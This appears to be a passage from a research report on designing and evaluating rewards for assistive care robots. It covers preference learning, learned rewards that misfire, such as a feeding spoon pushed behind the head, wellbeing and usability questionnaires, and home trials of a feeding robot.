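The correlations with the care-quality score are weaker evidence than they look. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned this score after reading the conversation, rating whether the caregiver understood and addressed the patient's concerns, showed empathy, and kept distress from escalating. PACES scores the emotional course, which Song and colleagues describe as "a direct function" of the distress and resistance levels. The correlations therefore largely show that two measures of the same simulated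 patient agree.

One of their experiments supports this interpretation. They changed an existing training method to give credit for distress and resistance turn by turn instead of once per conversation. PACES rose from 0.71 to 0.81, but the other two quality scores, for professional manner and for respect and partnership, rose by only 0.01 each. The caregiver got better at handling distress and resistance but hardly any better at treating the patient with dignity.

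The correlations with human preference don't depend on an AI judge, but the raters were also reading about simulated patients. If DemMA writes that the patient stops crying, most readers will favour the caregiver who achieved it, though a real person might have gone on crying. Annotators with caregiving or clinical experience gave DemMA an average of 4.32 out of 5 for realism, and the distress and resistance levels they assigned matched DemMA's on about 80% of turns. This is good evidence that the labels fit the text, but not that people with dementia respond as DemMA does.

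None of the raters had dementia either. A caregiver may be pleased when a patient agrees to take a pill, while the patient may feel talked into it.

The raters also generally preferred the trained model to its competitors. Training heavily on a reward can make it a worse measure of what people want, and this preference suggests that didn't happen here. But the training used the full set of rewards and the veto, so the result doesn't show that training only to reduce distress and resistance would be safe.

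### Comparing a return's ranking with a person's

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to give each a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such choices to check a reward function. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient looks at pairs of attempts and measures how often the attempt with the higher return is also the one that the person prefers:

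coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs whose order by return matches the person's ordering, and Q is the number whose order is reversed. X is the number of pairs that tie only on return, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

The hypothetical feeding robot described at the start has four pieces of food to deliver. It loses one point per second for every 10 centimetres between the spoon and the mouth, and gains five points for each piece eaten. Suppose a person ranks four attempts from best to worst, as in the table, and the designer tries three different values for the penalty per fallen piece.

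| Attempt, from best to worst | Return, penalty 1 | Return, penalty 2 | Return, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: three pieces in, one falls | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Hurried: two in, two fall | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Timid: spoon stops 10 cm short | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Clumsy: spoon arrives early, all four fall | −5 | −9 | −13 |
| Coefficient | 0.33 | 0.82 | 1 |

Four attempts make six pairs. With a penalty of 1, the return reverses two of them (careful versus hurried and timid versus clumsy), so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. With a penalty of 2, those two pairs tie and the other four agree, so the coefficient is 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82. With a penalty of 3, all six agree. The designer can find this out without training a robot on any of the three reward functions.

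Doubling every reward leaves the coefficient unchanged, which helps because returns have no natural unit. But the coefficient gives every reversed pair the same weight, whether the person slightly preferred one of two meals or was injured during one of them. It also covers only the attempts that people compared.

So far, the evidence that the coefficient helps designers comes from games and toy problems. In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. Access to the coefficient raised their rate of picking one that produced a good policy by 41%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 practitioners on a harder task, setting eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert whose preferences the practitioners had to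 match. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not. With such small groups, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

A reliable coefficient may also need more judgements than care recipients can comfortably give. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a driving game, found that the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents would win later comparisons only when the set of preferences was large enough. Its design process collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

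### Learning what people prefer

Designers can also use people's choices to build the reward function in the first place. This is preference learning, and it seems a natural remedy for weights that researchers have guessed. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose the attempt with the higher return, but not always:

probability of choosing B over A = e^(return of B) / (e^(return of A) + e^(return of B))

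If the two returns are equal, the probability that a person chooses B is 50%. The probability is 73% if B's return is one point higher and 95% if it is three points higher. The learning program adjusts the reward function to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Researchers in assistive robotics have adapted this idea in several ways, some of which don't produce a reward function. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses bed bathing, where a robot may have to lean across someone's chest to wash the far arm. Reducing the force on one part of the body can increase it on another, so the robot has to know which part matters more. The person gives feedback in ordinary words, such as "my stomach hurts a bit". The robot then moves away, tries different orders of priority in a simulated copy of the scene, and resumes with the best one. Its controller prevents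 lower priorities from interfering with higher ones, so it doesn't need numerical weights to compare discomfort in different parts of the body.

The first version of the comfort limits combined published pain thresholds with a survey of 98 adults, 49 of whom reported a disability, about where they would let a robot touch them. This is a sensible starting point, but someone willing to let a robot touch their back may not be willing to let it press hard there.

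Eight people without visible mobility limitations then tried the robot, which wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Seven preferred PrioriTouch to a simpler rule that gave priority to whichever part was furthest over its limit. If people had no real preference, at least seven of the eight would choose PrioriTouch in about one in 28 such tests. The average ratings on a five-point scale were closer. PrioriTouch scored 4.82 for comfort and the simpler rule 4.65, and for task performance they scored 3.06 and 2.53. Participants found both methods comfortable but neither especially good at cleaning. Madan and colleagues also tried a form of reinforcement learning that adjusted the robot's behaviour while it was operating, but 20 minutes of training did not reduce excessive force.

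People with paralysis took part in a study of how much effort it takes to express a preference. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, recruited ten adults whose conditions included stroke and spinal cord injury. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, with a person controlling its arm remotely. They then stated their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing, using each of three methods:

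| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| Comments in their own words | 6 minutes 16 seconds |
| Choosing between pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 minutes, with about 41 of 153 choices made |

At that pace, all 153 choices would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated making pairwise choices as much more tiring than commenting freely. The questionnaire was also easy, but researchers would have to write a new one for every new thing the robot could do.

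A language model turned each person's comments into rules, such as keeping further away when approaching from a certain side. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people had asked for, and the participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them. The study shows that people with paralysis can express preferences this way without much fatigue. But no robot followed the rules, so the study didn't test whether they would like the result.

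Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, try to make teaching a robot less frustrating. A program that always picks the most informative question tends to offer options that its current estimate scores equally. As the estimate improves, these become options that the person likes only moderately, so the robot seems to make no progress. Their method, CMA-ES-IG, generates behaviours around its current best guess, sorts them into groups, and shows the person one from the centre of each group. The options therefore get better over time but remain different enough to rank.

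CMA-ES-IG was tested on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four options 30 times. When preferences depended on 32 features of the robot's behaviour, its average match with the user's true preferences was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.37 for a method that chose the most informative questions. With only four features, that method did slightly better (0.93 against 0.88). Real users also preferred CMA-ES-IG when they taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make gestures. However, they were judging the experience of teaching the robot, and handing over objects involves far less risk and intimacy than bathing someone.

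### Learned rewards that pass the test and fail in use

A learned reward function can predict preferences almost perfectly and still train a robot that performs its task very badly. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using Assistive Gym's feeding and scratching tasks. They generated the preferences from Assistive Gym's own reward function instead of asking people, so they knew what the learned reward should have been. This made the reward easier to learn than it would be from real people, who change their minds and make mistakes.

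They produced 324 attempts at each task, ranging from skilled to completely random, and compared every possible pair, 52,326 in all. They fitted a reward function to these pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from new attempts. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs that the learned reward ordered correctly | 97.6% | 92.8% |
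| Task success, trained on the learned reward | 60% | 1% |
| Task success, trained on the true reward | 99% | 97% |
| True return, trained on the learned reward | −27 | −47 |
| True return, trained on the true reward | 129 | 248 |

If none of the new pairs were ties, these accuracies correspond to Trajectory Alignment Coefficients of about 0.95 for feeding and 0.86 for scratching. A designer would have good reason to be confident with those figures.

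For feeding, the bad policy had an average return of 277 under the learned reward, compared with only 124 for the good policy. The training algorithm found a policy that scored highly under the learned reward, so the error was in the reward and not simply in the search for a policy.

The feeding error concerns the difference between a distance and a signed distance. Let x be the position of the spoon along a line from front to back, with the mouth at 0. A spoon 30 centimetres in front of the mouth is at −30, and one 20 centimetres behind it is at +20. The reward should be highest at the mouth, as it is with minus the size of x. The learned reward instead kept rising as x increased:

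| Position of the spoon | Correct reward, −\|x\| | Signed-distance reward, x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind it | −20 | +20 |

The two formulas are identical in front of the face. Nearly all the attempts in the data approached from the front, so the wrong formula predicted almost every preference correctly. Training then pushed the robot to increase x as far as it could, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

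The learned reward for scratching had a similar error and another one. It rewarded certain movements of two joints in the robot's arm, which had happened to accompany good scratching in the data. The trained robot kept its tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in circles.

This is the same breakdown that Laidlaw and colleagues describe for correlated proxies, but here the proxy came from preferences instead of a designer's guess. A correlation like Song and colleagues' can miss this breakdown, because a reward may closely match people's judgement of ordinary care but completely contradict their judgement of the behaviour it leads a robot to adopt.

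A learned reward can also fail when it lacks relevant information. In another of Tien and colleagues' feeding experiments, a learned reward with all the relevant information produced 97% success. Without the food's location, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward achieved 99% success, even though the policy couldn't observe the food. Pain, cold and embarrassment are much harder for a robot to sense than food on a spoon, so a reward learned from real care recipients' choices would often miss some of the reasons for those choices.

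### Attempts to prevent these failures

Raising the number of preference pairs from 780 to 52,326 increased feeding success from 6% to 60%, but scratching success never exceeded about 1%. People could not supply preferences on this scale, because 52,326 choices would take about 640 hours at the pace of Shankar and colleagues' participants.

Tien and colleagues also penalised the robot for straying from situations like those in the data. This made performance worse, because the robot learned to exploit errors in the program that measured how far it had strayed. Laidlaw and colleagues later had more success with similar constraints, including in their insulin simulation, so the idea may still be sound.

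Performance on the scratching task improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just completed a proper scratch, because the learning program no longer had to infer what a scratch was from positions and forces. In physical care, a designer could similarly add inputs for whether the person has said "stop" or complained of pain, though someone would first have to know which events matter.

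The newer care methods avoid some of the danger by giving the learning program less freedom. PrioriTouch learns only the order of a fixed list of goals, and its robot follows a path that a person has demonstrated by remote control. Shankar and colleagues' rules choose among preset speeds and distances. These limits prevent both methods from learning to put a spoon behind someone's head, but they also restrict people to the options the designers provided.

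Learned rewards have also worked with real people, as in Hao and colleagues' dressing robot. Its later training used recordings of real dressing, which may have kept it close to behaviour that the reward could score accurately.

In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues turned their coefficient into a method for learning rewards, called Soft-TAC. The usual method penalises a reward function for scoring a rejected option above the chosen one, and the penalty grows without limit as the gap widens, so a few mistaken choices can distort the result. Soft-TAC limits this penalty. They proved that, in an idealised case, mistaken choices do not change the best-fitting reward if they make up fewer than half of the choices about any given pair. Soft-TAC did at least as well as the usual method in three standard control tasks, and it captured different driving styles more clearly in a realistic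 driving game.

This should help with people who are tired or unsure, but it doesn't solve the spoon problem, because under Soft-TAC a reward is correct if it orders every pair in the data correctly. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every attempt, the signed-distance reward meets that criterion as easily as the true one. To tell the two apart, people would have to judge some attempts in which the spoon goes past the mouth, presumably in simulation or on video.

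Even collecting new preferences during training may not be enough to produce a good policy. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly took new attempts from the latest policy, added preferences about them to the data, and trained both the reward and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the learned reward still predicted preferences well, but the policy still performed badly.

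## How wellbeing, usability and acceptability are measured

A person's choice between two robot-assisted meals shows which one they preferred, but not whether either left them better off than before the robot arrived. Finding that out requires measuring the care outcome itself. *From Technical Performance to Assistive Validity* (Giraldo and Sacchi, 2026) cites a count of 159 instruments for assistive technology. The table lists the main ones that could suit a robot that feeds, washes or dresses people.

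| Instrument | Questions | Scale | Who answers | Care outcome it can stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) | 9 | −0.17 to 1 | Care recipient or a proxy | Wellbeing, where care can affect it |
| ICEpop Capability measure for Older people (ICECAP-O) | 5 | 0 to 1 | Care recipient or a proxy | Wellbeing in general |
| QUALIDEM | 37, or 18 for very severe dementia | A score for each area of life | Care staff | Visible signs of wellbeing in dementia |
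| Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale (PIADS) | 26 | −3 to 3 | Device user | The device's effect on confidence and independence |
| Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with Assistive Technology (QUEST 2.0) | 12 | 1 to 5 | Device user | Satisfaction, a part of usability |
| Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM) | Up to 5 problems | 1 to 10 | Care recipient, with a therapist | Usability for the person's own goals |
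| System Usability Scale (SUS) | 10 | 0 to 100 | Whoever operates the robot | Usability |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | 6 | 0 to 100 | Whoever does the task | Effort, a part of usability |
| Almere model questionnaire | About 40 | 1 to 5 | Older person | Acceptability |
| Zarit Burden Interview | 22 | 0 to 88 | Family caregiver | The caregiver's wellbeing |
| Time records | None | Minutes | Caregiver or observer | The caregiver's workload |

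### Wellbeing and quality of life

ASCOT covers eight parts of life that care can improve: control over daily life, personal cleanliness, food and drink, safety, social contact, worthwhile activity, a clean and comfortable home, and dignity. For each, the person picks one of four statements, ranging from the ideal to serious unmet need. Researchers weight the answers by how much people value each part. On the resulting scale, 1 is the best possible score, 0 is equivalent to being dead, and anything below 0 is worse than being dead (Rand, Malley and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and test-retest reliability of the self-completion adult social care outcomes toolkit*).

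The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) has two questions about dignity, but only the one about how care services treat the person counts towards the score. Rand, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies*, explain that the other question separates out the effect of needing care. This would help in a study of a bathing robot, because someone can hate needing help to wash and still have no complaint about the robot.

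The 2017 study interviewed some people with physical or sensory disabilities twice, one to three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between people. That is good enough for comparing groups, but a single person's score is less dependable. *Comparing Measurement Properties of the EQ-5D-3L, ICECAP-O, and ASCOT*, by Van Leeuwen, Bosmans and colleagues, reports a standard measurement error of less than 10% of the scale in frail older adults.

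Suppose the error is the full 10%. A change score contains two such errors, so one person's score must change by about 1.96 × √2 × 10%, or 28% of the scale, before we can be 95% confident that the change is real. On ASCOT that is 0.32 points, or about 0.065 for the average of 25 people. A change too small to detect this way might still matter to the person. ASCOT may also be insensitive to change. *Understanding the extent to which PROMs and PREMs used with older people*, a review of measures for people with severe frailty, lists a weak correlation of 0.34 for its responsiveness.

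An interview version of ASCOT needs only one meeting. *Day centres for older people* explains that people describe their life now and what they would expect it to be like without the service, and the difference is the service's "gain". But they have to imagine that nothing replaces the service. Suppose a man scores 0.7 with a feeding robot and expects 0.3 with no help, a gain of 0.4. If he scored 0.8 when his daughter fed him, replacing her with the robot has lowered his quality of life by 0.1.

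The ICECAP-O questionnaire measures what older people are able to do and be in terms of attachment (love and friendship), security, role, enjoyment and control, whether or not care services can do much to influence these. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play*, a systematic review, found only two studies that had given the questionnaire to the same people twice. Both reported an intraclass correlation above 0.7, though one also found systematic disagreement within each question. A Hungarian study, *Capability of well-being*, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.97.

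ASCOT and ICECAP-O can rank the same two robots in opposite orders. In the ASCOT wording that *Dutch translation and cross-cultural validation of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* reproduces, control includes being able to "have things done for you as you like and when you want". The best ICECAP-O answer on control is being completely independent. Imagine a woman with weak arms who tries two feeding robots:

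| Robot | ASCOT answer on control | ICECAP-O answer on control |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds her whenever she asks | As much control as she wants | Independent in a few things |
| Supports her arm so that she feeds herself, but only at set times | Some control, but not enough | Independent in many things |

If the user's other answers stay the same, the robot that feeds her gets the higher ASCOT score and the one that supports her arm gets the higher ICECAP-O score, so the researcher's choice of questionnaire partly determines which robot rates better.

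Towers, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life*, collected staff ratings of 748 care-home residents. ICECAP-O scores correlated at 0.55 with residents' ability to do everyday tasks unaided, compared with 0.34 for ASCOT. The ICECAP-O correlation may be high partly because staff answered for residents. *Does the ICECAP-O cover the physical, mental and social functioning* cites correlations with physical functioning of 0.30 to 0.49 among frail older people and social care users, but 0.72 in a study where nurses answered for people with dementia.

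People with advanced dementia often can't complete these questionnaires, so with QUALIDEM, care staff rate how often in the past week a resident smiled, cried, made restless movements and so on. This takes about ten minutes, according to *Mood and behavioral problems are important predictors of quality of life*. Ratings used to be acceptably consistent only when two nurses did them together. In *Item distribution, internal consistency and inter-rater reliability*, Dichter, Schwab and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide with examples and had four caregivers separately rate each of 91 residents. Agreement was at least 0.79 on almost every subscale, but only 0.64 for negative emotions in very severe dementia.

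A serious drawback of using QUALIDEM to study care robots is that its "care relationship" subscale gives residents higher scores for accepting help and lower scores for rejecting it or criticising the daily routine. A resident who pushes a bathing robot away would therefore score worse than one who has given up objecting. Also, 39% of residents in Towers and colleagues' sample already had the highest possible QUALIDEM score for enjoying food, so a feeding robot could not have raised their scores.

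### Effects of a device

PIADS is a list of 26 items such as independence, embarrassment and happiness. Users rate how much the device has lowered or raised each one, from −3 to 3, so a robot that makes someone feel worse can get a negative score. The three subscales, for competence, adaptability and self-esteem, may overlap a good deal. *Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version of Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices* found that a single overall factor fitted the answers almost as well as three. According to *Assistive Technology Needs and Measurement of the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Technologies*, the scale appears to predict whether people keep or abandon a device, which would also make it relevant to acceptability.

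Eight of the twelve QUEST 2.0 questions are about satisfaction with the device, including its size, weight, safety, comfort and effectiveness, and the other four are about the service that supplied it. *Cross-Cultural Validation of Quebec User Satisfaction with Assistive Technology 2.0* reports a high test–retest reliability of 0.88 over one to two weeks. A questionnaire can be this reliable and still not distinguish fairly satisfied people from very satisfied ones.

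In *The Rasch Analysis Shows Poor Construct Validity and Low Reliability*, Caronni, Ramella and colleagues (2023) analysed the device questions in 250 questionnaires from 111 patients and caregivers. Fifteen people gave the highest possible score throughout. The questions' reliability in distinguishing between people was 0.71, below the 0.8 needed to separate three levels of satisfaction. Total scores were also unsuitable for comparing different types of device, so a feeding arm that scores 4.5 has not necessarily satisfied its users more than a wheelchair that scores 4.2.

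The COPM rates everyday problems that each person identifies. *Perceived Benefit and Satisfaction With a Tablet Computer and an Emergency Smartwatch* describes how an occupational therapist helped each older adult identify up to five everyday issues, which the person and a relative then rated. In the standard form, people rate their performance and satisfaction from 1 to 10, and therapists commonly treat a change of two points as meaningful. One person might choose eating soup without spilling it, and another might choose eating with friends. The measure is therefore very relevant to each person, but averaging scores across people mixes different goals.

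### Usability and effort

The SUS has ten statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the odd-numbered statements, which are favourable, the points are the answer minus 1. For the even-numbered ones, which are unfavourable, they are 5 minus the answer. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score out of 100. Here are one hypothetical person's answers about a feeding robot, with the statements shortened:

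| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 1 | 0 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 1 | 4 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
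| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |
| Score | | 31 × 2.5 = 77.5 |

*RoboPlayground* (2026) gives 68 as the threshold for an above-average score, so this robot scored above average with someone who strongly disagrees that they would like to use it often. Each statement is worth at most 10 points out of 100, so a robot that nobody wants to use often could still score 90, which makes the SUS a poor measure of acceptability.

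Overall usability scores can also be good when users have doubts about independence. In *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026), a study of a partly automated prosthetic hand, usability ratings were favourable overall and 75% of participants felt confident using the system, but some doubted that they could use it entirely on their own. Independent use may be what prosthesis users care about most.

NASA-TLX covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Many researchers use the "raw" version, the plain average of the six ratings. Lower scores mean less workload. In *WanderGuide* (2025), five blind people who explored a building with a guide robot gave it SUS scores of 72.5 to 90 and raw TLX scores of 15 to 28. Both sets of scores looked good, and earlier studies of people with special needs typically found TLX scores of 26 to 48. But the ratings for performance,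 effort and frustration were less favourable than the other three, which the researchers took as a sign that some users found the exploration unsatisfying.

In care, less effort is not always better. Liu and colleagues' robot sometimes held a water bottle further away so that people could use more of their own reach. Stretching for the bottle would worsen the TLX score, even if the person was glad to do it.

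Researchers also adapt these questionnaires, which makes their scores harder to compare. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), which tested a medication robot for dementia care, combined nine questions adapted from the SUS and another questionnaire, then converted the result to a scale of 0 to 100. The SUS threshold of 68 points doesn't apply to that score, although both scales run from 0 to 100.

### Acceptance

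The Almere model is a theory of why older people accept or refuse assistive robots. Its questionnaire includes statements about usefulness, enjoyment, anxiety, trust and whether the person intends to use the robot. Giraldo and Sacchi found documented evidence of its reliability and validity. Researchers can use the questionnaire before someone meets the robot, just afterwards, or after a period of use.

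Which part of acceptability the answers measure depends on when people are asked. An intention to use the robot, stated after one demonstration, shows some willingness to accept its help but doesn't show that the person would keep using it. Research cited by Caronni and colleagues found that about one in three patients no longer uses an assistive device a year after getting it. Some of these patients had got better or worse, so giving up a device doesn't always mean rejecting it. Records of use, combined with a question about why people stopped, would be better evidence.

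Giraldo and Sacchi also warn against treating acceptance or trust as evidence that people have control. Someone may be happy to use a feeding robot without knowing how to interrupt it. They recommend measuring separately whether people can understand, correct, refuse and stop what the robot does, all of which matter for consent.

### Caregivers

The Zarit Burden Interview has 22 questions about how often caregivers feel strained, for example because they have too little time for themselves. Each answer scores 0 to 4, and a higher total means a heavier burden. ASCOT also has a version for unpaid carers, with questions about looking after themselves, having time and space to be themselves, and feeling supported. This version isn't suitable for paid staff. In their 2025 review, Rand and colleagues criticise a trial that used it to assess how new software affected home-care workers, because it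 was probably not sensitive enough to detect effects on them. ASCOT has had a separate workforce version since 2024.

Measurements of caregiver time depend on which minutes are counted. Suppose a caregiver spends 30 minutes feeding someone by hand. With a robot, they spend 5 minutes setting it up, stay within earshot for a 45-minute meal, and then spend 10 minutes cleaning it. Hands-on time falls from 30 minutes to 15, so a researcher who recorded only hands-on work would report that the robot had halved the caregiver's workload. But the time the caregiver can't leave doubles from 30 minutes to an hour.

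### Sources of misleading answers

Many people answer more positively than their circumstances suggest. Van Leeuwen, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Exploration of the content validity and feasibility*, had ten older adults think aloud while they filled in ASCOT, ICECAP-O and a health questionnaire. One woman chose the ICECAP-O answer for complete independence, although she had earlier said she did nothing in the household herself. A man with rheumatoid arthritis, who was in pain all day, said "I have pain but don't feel it anymore" and reported only moderate pain because others had it worse.

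This kind of adaptation could hide a robot's benefits as well as its harms. Someone who has got used to rushed, cold baths may rate them as fine, so a better bath has little room to raise the score. People also misunderstand questions. Participants answering ASCOT's question about safety mostly thought of crime rather than falls or physical harm, so a good safety score might not reflect the risk of injury from a robot arm.

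Politeness probably adds to the problem when the interviewer also built the robot. It should help to have someone else collect the answers, or to ask people to choose between two robots without telling them which one the researchers prefer. Novelty can distort early answers in either direction, because a first session may be exciting or frightening. Repeating the questions after several weeks would show whether the first impression lasted.

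When someone rates another person's quality of life, the rating partly reflects the rater's own life. Towers and colleagues' study collected answers to a single question about overall quality of life for 613 residents. Only 15% answered without help, 57% had help from staff, and staff answered alone for the remaining 28%. Dichter and colleagues note that proxy ratings of people with dementia are systematically lower than self-ratings, and that they vary with the rater's attitudes, burden and satisfaction with life. A robot that eases the burden on staff may therefore change their ratings of residents even if the residents' lives stay the same.

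The proxy version of ASCOT reduces one source of confusion by having staff give both their own opinion and what they think the resident would say. But when staff in Towers and colleagues' study rated what the resident would say, they left the questions on dignity and control blank most often, in about 5% to 7% of cases. In *How Loan Bank of Assistive Technology Impacts on Life of Persons*, a study of loaned equipment such as bathing and transfer aids, ten people who answered PIADS for themselves gave the devices an average of 0.98 for adaptability, while 13 caregivers gave an average of 0. The groups were small and rated different people's devices, so the difference doesn't prove that the caregivers were wrong.

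A comfort rating after one session doesn't measure wellbeing. Participants in Madan and colleagues' bathing study found a short wipe comfortable, but a person who needs the robot for every wash might find it comfortable too and still feel that they had lost control over their day. Using only one question from a broader questionnaire doesn't solve this. Rand and colleagues' review describes two completed trials that used a single ASCOT question and found no significant effect, perhaps partly because four possible answers leave little room to show change.

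### What robotics studies measure

Akalin and Loutfi surveyed reinforcement learning in social robots in 2021 and found that studies most often evaluated a robot by the reward it collected over time, even though the survey included only studies with physical robots and human interaction. Eight studies showed how learning progressed without mentioning how a participant would perceive the resulting behaviour. In several, the reward was the change in the robot's own "wellbeing", a number for how well its simulated needs were met. Other studies combined rewards or task results with questionnaires.

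Giraldo and Sacchi's 2026 review of AI-based assistive technology, most of it robotic, compared 16 evaluation methods, including PIADS, QUEST 2.0 and the Almere model. Fifteen explicitly covered the person, usually through satisfaction, acceptance or trust, and nine covered the person's activities. Only one explicitly covered participation, meaning involvement in life situations such as work or family life. Only PIADS and IPPA explicitly measured changes in everyday life over time. IPPA is an interview in which people choose problems they face and rate their difficulty before and after getting a device. The review may have missed some methods because it didn't search two databases that cover rehabilitation and human–computer interaction.

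One proposal is to judge assistive technologies by "assistive validity", the extent to which technical performance becomes accessible, controllable, safe and meaningful support for a particular person in particular conditions. A return with high assistive validity would be a good proxy for care in much the sense used in this report. The criterion does not yet have a questionnaire or score to measure it.

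The choice of respondents matters as much as the choice of questions. In *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024) attribute the lack of participants with the relevant disabilities partly to difficulties with recruitment and transport. Researchers sometimes recruit professionals instead. In *Exercise Specialists Evaluation of Robot-led Physical Therapy for People with Parkinsons Disease* (2025), exercise specialists completed both NASA-TLX and PIADS after a session with the robot. Their scores are useful as expert opinion about the therapy but can't show how the robot affects the self-esteem of someone with Parkinson's.

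## Field studies and trials of robots in homes and care facilities

Someone who has eaten ten meals with a feeding robot at home can judge it better than someone who has tried it once in a laboratory. Even when a robot earns a high return and succeeds at its task, people may not accept it or benefit from it. Home studies can show whether they do.

Home studies provide much less evidence about returns, because users or conventional programs control most of the robots. If a robot wasn't trained to maximise a return, its success in a home shows only how much task success matters to the person living there. Even researchers who build care simulators have used methods other than reinforcement learning in homes. Zackory Erickson, who led the work on Assistive Gym, co-authored three of the home studies below, and in the two most recent the user steers the robot. Two RCareWorld co-authors later took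 a feeding robot into people's homes, where it ran on programmed skills.

### Feeding robots

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) describe a feeding robot they built from a Jaco arm, a camera and a fork. They developed it with two people who had quadriplegia: Tyler Schrenk, who died a few months before the first planned home test, and his friend Jonathan Ko. The user opens a web page on a phone or tablet and taps the bite they want in a picture of the plate. The robot skewers the bite, waits until the user is ready, finds their face with its camera and brings the fork to their mouth. Someone else has to set up the robot and cut the food.

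The robot uses LinUCB to choose among seven ways of moving the fork. LinUCB learns during use which movement suits food of a given appearance. It is a bandit algorithm, a simple relative of reinforcement learning in which learning is based on the immediate result of each choice, not on rewards added up over a sequence of steps. It is the closest thing to reinforcement learning in these home studies, but it covers only one part of the meal and provides no simulated return to compare with how people felt about eating.

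Ko and five other people who need help with eating each used the robot for one meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The table shows how often the robot picked up the bite, the median time per bite, and how many times the researchers stepped in. It also gives questionnaire scores for workload (NASA-TLX, where lower is better) and usability (SUS, converted to a grade where C is average).

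| Person | Bites picked up | Time per bite | Interventions | Workload | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 79% | 2 min 26 s | 1 | 18 | D |
| P2 | 65% | 1 min 10 s | 10 | 29 | C |
| P3 | 69% | 1 min 0 s | 7 | 38 | F |
| P4 | 88% | 1 min 10 s | 3 | 20 | A+ |
| P5 | 79% | 1 min 15 s | 1 | 19 | B+ |
| Ko | 78% | 1 min 41 s | 2 | 19 | A |

The robot picked up almost the same share of bites for P1, P5 and Ko, yet they graded its usability D, B+ and A, respectively. P1 used a slower version, which may explain the D. P3 had the fastest bites but gave the lowest grade. He can sometimes feed himself, and his own technique already gave him much of what the robot offered, though he thought the robot would help people without such a technique.

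Across the six people, the rank correlation between success at picking up food and usability is 0.6. If the two were unrelated, a sample of six would still show a positive correlation at least this strong about one time in eight. The result is compatible with task success mattering a lot, but it also shows how differently people can judge usability at the same success rate.

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. He spent some days in his wheelchair and others in bed, so the positions of his head, the plate and the robot arm kept changing. Reflections interfered with face detection, and a caregiver once put a cap on him to stop his forehead from shining. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites without his help in only five of the ten meals, and delivered at least 80% without his help in six.

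Ko finished the meals by taking over some of the work. When he didn't trust the robot to find his face, he steered it himself, and he worked out a resting position from which moving one joint brought the fork to his mouth. He described feeding himself as "weirdly empowering", even if it took three times as long. An occupational therapist judged that his independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver stands by and helps occasionally.

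A robot's autonomous success rate would be a poor measure of these meals. It would count the bites that Ko steered as failures, though he thought being able to take over was part of what made the robot good. A reward that penalised elapsed time would also be lower for a slow dinner that he enjoyed.

The benefit to Ko depended on what else he was doing. He achieved three of his five goals for the week: eating while watching television, eating dinner alongside a caregiver, and feeding himself while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because the robot needed his attention and he couldn't dictate text while chewing. He said he wouldn't use the robot for every meal. It handled pizza well, but ramen was too difficult, and his caregivers fed him when mornings were rushed. He expected them to say "Let me just feed you" if setting up the robot took too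 long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

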